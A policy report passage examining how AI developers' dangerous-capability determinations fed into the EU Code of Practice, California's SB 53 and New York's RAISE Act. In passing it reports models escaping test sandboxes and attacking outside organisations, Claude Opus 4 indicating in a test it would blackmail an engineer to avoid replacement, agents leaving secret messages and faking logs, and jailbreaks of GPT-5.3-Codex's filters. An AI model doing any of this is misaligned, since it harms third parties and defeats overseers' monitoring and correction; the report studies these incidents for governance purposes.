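By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. By signing, all three developers that made CBRN determinations in 2025 promised to define tiers and write Model Reports.

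It is unclear how far companies have translated their own capability levels into EU tiers. The Code does not require them to publish a table showing, for example, which tier corresponds to High in biology. The full Framework goes to the AI Office, and a public summary could omit the mapping, so its absence from a published framework would prove little about whether a company has made one. METR (2025) published an example framework for the final Code that companies can work from, with sections on risk acceptance, similarly safe models and forecasts of higher tiers.

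The Commission's page for the Code contains no guidance on company levels such as ASL-3 or High. It mentions a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is supposed to help companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to discuss whether different companies' thresholds are equivalent.

Outside groups have begun to assess developers against the Code without waiting for such guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared public reports on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the Code's standard for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Such a comparison can show whether a company tested thoroughly enough for its conclusion to be credible, but not whether the conclusion was right.

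The obligations took effect for new models on 2 August 2025. If each model went on sale in the EU on the day of its launch, only GPT-5, of the four models with a positive CBRN determination, had to comply from the start. Deep Think launched one day before the obligations took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the obligations by demanding information and access to models, ordering recalls and fining companies up to 3% of their annual sales.

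The first known cases under these powers concern attacks by AI models on outside organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

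Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the models escaped during tests of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. The incidents are therefore linked to capability determinations, because companies use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. But the reported questions are about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. No account of the inquiries suggests that the Commission is examining whether OpenAI or Anthropic put a model at the wrong level.

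Even the narrower case may be difficult. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter have suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code offers some support for that view, since signatories recognise in its first recital that they should also manage systemic risks during development, including before a model's release. However, the Code can't extend the law it is based on. If the Commission establishes that it can act on what happens inside a company's tests, it would have a stronger basis for questioning the determinations based on them.

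## The California Report on Frontier AI Policy and the legislative record of SB 53

California left a fuller record of its sources than the EU Code's drafters, who named almost none of the documents they used. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of academics wrote to advise the governor, includes references, and legislative staff then explained the case for SB 53 in written analyses. Legislators can act on a company's determination without mentioning it in the law, so these documents could show influence that doesn't appear in the statute.

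### A report commissioned after a veto

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill, reproduces much of the veto message. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Developers' capability determinations come close to this kind of analysis because they describe what the newest models can do and often what the next ones might do.

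Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise him. In December 2024, their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), promised a final report for the governor and the legislature by the following summer. It published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers.

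*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures. It also recommends whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but takes no position on any bill.

### What changed between March and June

The working group had settled on its main recommendations by March. CalMatters reported that the draft pushed lawmakers towards greater transparency, and Anthropic welcomed that emphasis. On 28 March, eight weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3, Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reported that the proposals also included third-party audits and that Wiener already wanted to model SB 53 on the report.

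Bommasani and colleagues list the changes they made for the final version. They added several paragraphs of new evidence to the introduction after some commenters on the draft pointed to newer evidence of risk and to the growth of company safety frameworks. They also strengthened their criticism of rules based only on computing power, acknowledged that mandatory disclosure could raise free-speech problems, and put more weight on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition. None of the listed changes to the recommendations depends on a company's finding about a model.

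The company statements are on one page of the introduction, in a section on what had changed since the veto. Any statement dated after the draft report must be new in the final version.

| Company and model | Date of the statement | What the final report takes from it | Could it have been in the March draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no model named | Late February 2025 | Medium risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy | Yes |
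| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Late February 2025 | A "substantial probability" that the next model may require ASL-3 safeguards | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | After 9 April 2025 | The model passed the early warning alert threshold for cyberattacks | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them | No |

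In the terms used here, the final report cites the Opus 4 determination, the only one of the four available to its authors.

In their sentence about Opus 4, Bommasani and colleagues mistakenly write that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Taken literally, this means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. That was true, but Anthropic added them because the model might need them. Most readers will probably understand the intended meaning, and the sentence still conveys Anthropic's uncertainty.

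### What the authors concluded from the company statements

Bommasani and colleagues introduce these statements as evidence of "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The statements support this claim unevenly. A Medium rating shows a jump only when compared with an earlier rating, which they don't give. Anthropic's remark about its next model is a forecast. Google's alert concerned help with cyberattacks and indicated that a later version might reach the critical level, so it is not evidence about weapons.

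The case is stronger for biology, where the California Report on Frontier AI Policy calls the improvements "especially striking". It cites a test on which o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists and OpenAI's statement that it expected models to cross its High threshold in the near future. The report adds that Opus 4 had shown similar abilities, including helping users find dual-use biological knowledge and nuclear-grade uranium.

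The California Report on Frontier AI Policy does not mention Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial, which included a control group with only internet access. The omission is surprising because the report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. The trial was the most direct evidence on that question in the Opus 4 system card, and even a small trial is more informative about marginal risk than a multiple-choice score.

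The California Report on Frontier AI Policy concludes that evidence of CBRN and loss-of-control risks had grown even since the March draft. It does not conclude that any model was too dangerous to release, or that a finding like Anthropic's should trigger a legal duty. One page earlier, in a passage based on the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, the report calls the evidence for such risks inconclusive and argues that this is a reason to adopt policies that would produce more evidence. The newer company statements fit that argument, because the public has more reason to want to see developers' tests if developers are finding that they can't exclude serious capabilities.

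The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also explains why a developer's own account isn't enough. Tobacco companies knew that smoking was harmful and paid for research that created doubt about it. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately while telling the public that it was uncertain. Several commenters objected that AI companies behave better, since they publish safety frameworks and system cards. The Opus 4 determination supports the commenters to some extent, because Anthropic announced a possible danger in its own product. But a company that is open about one model can still misjudge the next, and the report's argument for independent checks doesn't depend on developers acting in bad faith.

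The California Report on Frontier AI Policy comes closest to giving capability determinations a legal role when it discusses which companies a law should cover. It suggests that a law against the misuse of dangerous capabilities could classify companies by their models' evaluation results. Under such a law, a finding that a model had reached a company's threshold might decide whether the strictest duties applied. The report calls this option promising but expresses doubt that anyone yet knows which evaluations to trust. It adds that companies' safety frameworks, with their explicit thresholds, might lead to an industry consensus. Developers also get these results only after building a model, which is too late for rules about how to train it. SB 53 instead applies to developers according to computing power and revenue.

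### The committee analysis of 11 September

The Senate passed its version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, six days after Anthropic released Opus 4 and three weeks before the working group's final report. The Assembly's privacy committee heard a heavily amended version on 11 September, and the full Assembly passed it the next day. By then, all four positive CBRN determinations were public.

John Bennett prepared the 29-page analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He discusses the dangers of frontier models at length but does not mention ASL-3, OpenAI's High capability level or Google DeepMind's early warning alerts. He does cite the Opus 4 system card for an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer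 to avoid replacement.

For biological weapons, Bennett relies on an MIT classroom exercise described in a 2023 paper by its organisers. Students without specialised training spent an hour with several chatbots, got around their safeguards and identified four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots explained how to make the pathogens and where to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. For chemical weapons, his example is from 2022, when researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity and it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours.

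The MIT exercise is weaker evidence than the system card Bennett had already cited. He quotes the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, but he does not compare the students in the exercise with students who had only a search engine. Anthropic's trial made this kind of comparison, with a much newer model. Bennett also writes, without a source, that a frontier model can "guide a user on how to manufacture a previously unknown pathogen". None of the developers had claimed this, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported gaps in the help their models gave. The developers' determinations would have given the committee more recent evidence and a more cautious claim.

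Bennett probably carried over some of the analysis from earlier in the year. His examples of modern frontier models are o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, all of which are on the working group's list of leading models as of March 2025. The committee had considered SB 53 before, and the latest amendments had gone into print only late the previous week, so he had little time to rewrite the background. This may explain why he missed the July and August announcements, but not why he omitted ASL-3, since he was using the document in which Anthropic justified it.

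Under the definitions used here, the committee's analysis ignored all four determinations and the evidence in the working group's report. Bennett's footnotes cite the report's pages on transparency, whistleblowers, incident reporting and thresholds, but not the page with the company statements.

The analysis includes long extracts from letters for and against the bill. Anthropic wrote in support that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards. It did not mention that it had activated ASL-3 under that policy four months earlier. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which opposed the bill unless amended, also quoted the working group, using its warning that small companies can build risky models to argue against a revenue threshold. Both sides treated the report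 as an authority on how to design the law, not as evidence about particular models.

### The Senate floor analysis and the bill's findings

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a separate analysis prepared for the Senate's final vote, includes a statement from Wiener's office that the working group had emphasised growing evidence of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The quoted words come from the working group's summary of the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, not from the company statements on the next page of its report, so the evidence behind them is older than every determination discussed here.

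Wiener's office also overstated the strength of the evidence, which Bommasani and colleagues had described as "unclear but growing". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, kept the word "unclear" when it quoted the same passage in a letter of support. That letter also contains the closest thing in the legislative record to a mention of the capability determinations, a remark that large developers "themselves warn that their AI systems could pose serious risks". The group did not name a model or capability level, and developers had been giving such general warnings for years.

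The sponsors' letter and the statement from Wiener's office both describe a bill that sends incident reports to the Attorney General, whereas the amended bill sent them to the Office of Emergency Services. Both documents therefore evidently predate the September amendments. They quote the June report, so they could have mentioned Opus 4, but they may predate some or all of the later determinations.

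SB 53 opens with legislative findings, which Bennett's summary describes only as "certain findings and declarations". In them, the Legislature endorses the working group's principles and expresses concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the same risks that Wiener's office had quoted. It also recognises that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The findings do not name a developer, a model or a capability level.

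Two months after the final votes, the advocacy group ARI made the argument that is missing from these documents. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the working group's sentence about growing CBRN evidence and adds that several companies had reported new biological risks from their models that year. This wording is looser than the companies', which had mostly said that they could not rule the risk out. ARI was arguing that the law was too weak to serve as a national standard, but a supporter of SB 53 could easily have used the determinations in September.

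### How much influence the record supports

The report clearly influenced the bill. Bennett writes that SB 53 seeks to implement the report's recommendations, and the Secure AI Project calls the report the foundation of the bill. The report also cites Anthropic's Opus 4 determination, but these facts don't show that the determination helped to shape SB 53.

However, the California Report cites the company statements, including the determination, in its introduction, to show that risks were growing. Supporters of SB 53 drew on the recommendations in later chapters, which cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and thresholds. The March draft already had chapters on these subjects, so the working group would very likely have given Wiener much the same advice if Anthropic had released Opus 4 under its old safeguards.

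The determinations could still have made the advice more persuasive. This can't have mattered much in the Senate, because it had passed the bill unanimously before the final report came out. They are more likely to have swayed Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill partly for lack of evidence. The report responded to that complaint in its new paragraphs by describing what had changed since his veto. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that these paragraphs affected his decision.

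SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks with capability thresholds, but this does not establish that the 2025 determinations influenced the bill, because companies had used that format since 2023. A provision that followed the reasoning of a precautionary determination would be much better evidence. For example, if Wiener had added a duty after 22 May to strengthen safeguards whenever tests could not rule out a CBRN capability, Anthropic's decision would be an obvious possible source. Emails or memos from Wiener's or Newsom's office could also establish influence if they linked a change in the bill, or the decision to sign it, to one of the determinations.

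## California's SB 53 as enacted and applied

As enacted, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) lets developers set their own capability thresholds and decide what happens when a model reaches one. It requires them to publish their results and follow their own rules, and the state's Attorney General can sue them if they don't. It does not require them to strengthen safeguards when tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. When the law took effect on 1 January 2026, decisions that companies had announced voluntarily in 2025 began to have legal consequences.

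### Coverage and catastrophic risk

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties relevant to this report fall only on large developers. Like the EU's compute threshold, California's compute and revenue thresholds don't depend on what a model can do.

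The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
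- evade the control of its developer or user

These categories only partly overlap with the companies' thresholds. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers any model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. If a criminal gang used such a model to find weaknesses and then directed the attack itself, there would be human oversight, so the attack would seem to fall outside the second category. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without posing a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

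The law also disregards information that people could find in substantially similar form in a public source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a competitor's model would give it too. This exclusion is close to the baseline Google DeepMind uses.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses the thresholds, which may be "multiple-tiered", that it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on those assessments. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company.

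The state sets no capability level of its own. ASL-3's CBRN threshold, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels could all satisfy this provision, and so could a single, much higher threshold. Unlike the EU Code, the law doesn't require a company to justify the level of risk it accepts or to leave a safety margin. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, still listed how detailed a framework must be among California's open design choices in November 2026.

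Developers can also change their thresholds. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change doesn't need government approval, so a company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to reach, provided it explained why.

The second document is a transparency report, which a company must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, a large developer summarises its catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report. Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, would now have to publish this information by the day of release.

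The term "results" is broad enough to include an inconclusive finding. Had the law applied in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to disclose, at least in summary, that its tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive. Anthropic did so voluntarily, but a developer that withheld such a finding now would be breaking the law.

Companies may still redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Google DeepMind could probably continue withholding its threat models on public safety grounds.

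Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a determination about an unreleased model may never become public.

### How a determination gains legal force

When a company's framework promises certain safeguards for every model it treats as High, the Attorney General knows which safeguards to look for once the company announces that a new model is High. If they are missing, the company has violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework, even if nobody has been harmed.

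The effect of a precautionary determination depends on how the company worded its framework. A promise that covers models "treated as" High applies even if the company has no proof of the capability. If the promise covers only models that have reached High, the company could argue that it never established that the model had done so and that it added the safeguards voluntarily.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a company that sincerely misreads its own framework and leaves out a safeguard.

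Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

Only the Attorney General can bring a case. ARI points out that the law provides no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The most useful tips would probably come from the people who run the tests. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

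The law gives developers a reason to avoid calling a model High, since doing so brings obligations that they would escape by calling the same model "close to High". The ban on misleading statements is a weak check on this, because the scores are often consistent with either conclusion and a reasonable judgement made in good faith isn't a violation.

### The amendments of summer 2025

The bill was considerably stronger in July 2025 than when the governor signed it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes the July version and the committee's proposed amendments.

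| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A separate definition | A list within the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in an attack | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Thresholds | Disclose when a model exceeds one, and the safeguards applied | Summarise assessments and their results |
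| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Explain the decision and the limits of the assessments behind it | No separate duty |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Updating who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

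The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill left the Appropriations Committee on 29 August in a weaker form and underwent dozens more changes by 5 September. Senator Wiener's spokesman said the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Judging by the official digests of the bill's successive versions, the first round of changes removed the audit requirement. The second removed the Attorney General's power to update definitions and the requirement to describe testing "in specific detail". It also renamed the "safety and security protocol" a "frontier AI framework", which is closer to what the companies call these documents.

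The change in wording on cyberattacks had more practical effect than dropping the separate definition of dangerous capabilities. The July version used that term only to define catastrophic risk and attached no duty to a dangerous capability by itself. The new cyberattack wording no longer covered help to human attackers, which is a large part of what companies test for.

The loss of audits matters more for capability determinations. The auditor would have assessed whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and would have sent a summary to the Attorney General. An audit could have shown whether the developer had run the tests it promised and applied the safeguards the results called for, though it would not necessarily have checked whether a determination was scientifically correct.

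The committee's disclosure rule is the provision closest to the events of 2025. It appeared eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and would have required developers to announce when a model exceeded a threshold. However, the committee presented it as one of the expert working group's recommendations, and its wording fits the Opus 4 determination poorly because Anthropic had not established that the model exceeded the threshold. The enacted wording is weaker in some respects, but it handles precautionary determinations better because a company must report its assessment results even if they are inconclusive.

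Wiener's supporters used company findings to promote the bill. In a press release, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener repeated the expert report's line about capability jumps and described SB 53 as putting developers' voluntary commitments into law. One of the bill's findings also refers to the expert report as reflecting advances in capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. That report indirectly links Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 to the statute.

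SB 53 names no determination, model or company level, and it has no provision for cases in which a company can't rule out a capability. Under the definitions used here, the drafters mirrored the framework format but ignored all four determinations.

### Routes to a statutory threshold

The Legislature could still write a company's level into law by amending the act. The only regular process that might lead to this starts with the Department of Technology, which must send the Legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said in its signing announcement that these would recommend appropriate updates to the law, but the statute limits them to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

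The department could in principle recommend defining a frontier model by its capabilities, but it has to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability determination does badly on all three criteria because it comes late and often depends on the developer's judgement. Operations and revenue are cruder measures, but they meet the criteria much better.

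The power the Attorney General lost also concerned only who was covered, so it would not have let the Attorney General decide how much help with a weapon is too much. No version of SB 53 described here gave any official that authority.

Capability determinations could also influence compliance less directly, through industry standards. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopted something like OpenAI's High level, every large developer would have to address it in its framework, though the law would not require anyone to use it. A determination could also serve as evidence in court, because a company that has said publicly that it cannot rule out a capability would struggle to argue later that the risk was unforeseeable.

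### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after the law took effect. In another precautionary determination, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) classified it as High in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to be classified that way.

The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. It matched the predecessor on a set of professional hacking challenges. The third test measures how consistently a model can exploit known types of flaws in web applications, and OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The newer model scored 90% on this test and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about one of the test's 34 challenges.

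OpenAI calls passing these tests necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could have defended a lower classification. It also had some supporting evidence, since Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder suite of multi-stage attacks.

Because of the High label, OpenAI guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations automatically and requiring frequent users of its riskier functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers run the model at scale. However, outside testers found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that consistently defeated the filter under test, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours.

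The complaint concerned a different danger, that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage their research or copy itself elsewhere. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework requires specific safeguards against such behaviour once a model is rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

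OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In a note in the system card, the company wrote that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also conceded in the note that the framework's wording is ambiguous and could lead readers to think the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy.

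There is little dispute that OpenAI lacked the safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI describes a system that checks its employees' use of Codex after the fact, and acknowledges that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. Its defence therefore depends on its claims that the framework did not require the safeguards for a model without long-range autonomy and that this model lacked such autonomy.

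The second claim is weaker than OpenAI's statement to Fortune suggests. The company admits that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the same card, it says the network attack results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. None of this shows that the model could escape or sabotage research unnoticed, which would take more than persistence. But OpenAI can't easily rule out an ability it can't measure well, and it had just treated that kind of uncertainty as a reason for caution about hacking.

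The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Both groups want strict enforcement, so they aren't neutral, but OpenAI's concession gives their reading some support.

If the Attorney General took the case, he would have little reason to challenge the transparency report, because OpenAI published its determination, test results and interpretation on the day of release. These disclosures would also help OpenAI defend against a charge of making misleading statements, particularly with the good-faith exception. He would have a stronger case that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI was bound by the published wording, which was all the public had, or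 by the meaning it intended.

OpenAI might also argue that the law does not cover the disputed safeguards, because a "frontier AI framework" covers only catastrophic risks as the statute defines them. That argument would be awkward for a company whose concern at this level is severe harm, but the definition permits it.

If OpenAI always meant the narrower rule, the promised clarification merely corrects the wording. But if the old text required the safeguards, the new text is a material change that needs a published justification, and it wouldn't excuse a release under the old rule.

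Nolan writes that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending partly on how long a violation lasts. The statute mentions severity but not duration, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a larger total would require several violations. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint's allegation is plausible, but no authority has publicly ruled on it.

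### The first year

In the same release, OpenAI extended a 2025 determination to a later model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so for the other models in the GPT-5 series, and applied the same safeguards. The new evidence was mixed, as the model scored above the median expert on virology troubleshooting but below the median expert on repairing published lab protocols, much as ChatGPT agent had in July 2025. OpenAI also modelled its two-stage cyber filter on the one it had built for ChatGPT agent's biological risks.

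OpenAI had thus turned a precautionary decision about one product into its default for a whole product family. Since January 2026, the company has also had to apply the safeguards attached to that default to comply with its framework. This did not require the Legislature to adopt OpenAI's biology level.

Companies can also loosen the promises that the law enforces. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a 2026 Future of Life Institute assessment, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as models approached certain limits. KQED doesn't connect these changes to SB 53. Companies may have become more cautious about what they promise because their commitments are now binding, but competition could also explain the changes.

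Cal OES has built the reporting system but said little about thresholds. Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and otherwise mostly restates the law. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, didn't answer directly but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and had begun briefing developers on their duties. Mission Local quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

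Snow also told the committee that OpenAI's biggest incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July, did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most types of incident the law lists require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out such deception. KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

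The incident arguably belonged in this last category. Mission Local reports that a METR investigation published in late August found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. It is debatable whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave his view before METR's findings came out, and Cal OES later told Mission Local only that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

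The break-in also makes the February complaint look more serious, because the Midas Project had asked whether OpenAI had adequate protection against its own models during internal use, and in July that protection failed. Different models were involved, so the break-in doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe or that OpenAI broke its framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, he is also watching whether the wider industry complies with state consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. It isn't clear whether he is examining OpenAI's compliance with its framework under SB 53.

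In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor such models for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. The change would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but the trigger would be a model's conduct, and developers would still set their own capability thresholds.

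From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish yearly reports on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish yearly reports on whistleblower complaints. These reports will provide the first official figures, but only as anonymised totals, so they are unlikely to show whether a particular company made a sound determination or followed it.

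## New York's RAISE Act

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. The rewritten version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 and, like that law, has no such ban.

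### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Gounardes introduced in the Senate on 27 March 2025. According to Plural Policy's bill record, *S 6953*, the final version appeared on 9 June and both houses passed it on 12 June.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covers developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A smaller model also counts if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing to train it to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

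The bill focuses on "critical harm", which it defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model causes or materially enables. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a CBRN weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

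Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to implement a "safety and security protocol" and publish it with redactions. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and, in detail, how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The tests had to consider whether people could misuse or modify the model, and whether it could evade control. But the bill mirrored only part of the framework format, because it didn't mention capability thresholds. A developer could have complied without saying which test result would trigger which safeguard.

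The June text also let developers keep their test results private. They had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but they had to publish only the protocol. Gounardes (2025) was therefore wrong to say, in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, that the bill required companies to publish their risk evaluations. Under this text, Anthropic could have kept its finding about Claude Opus 4 private.

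### How the ban would have treated a determination

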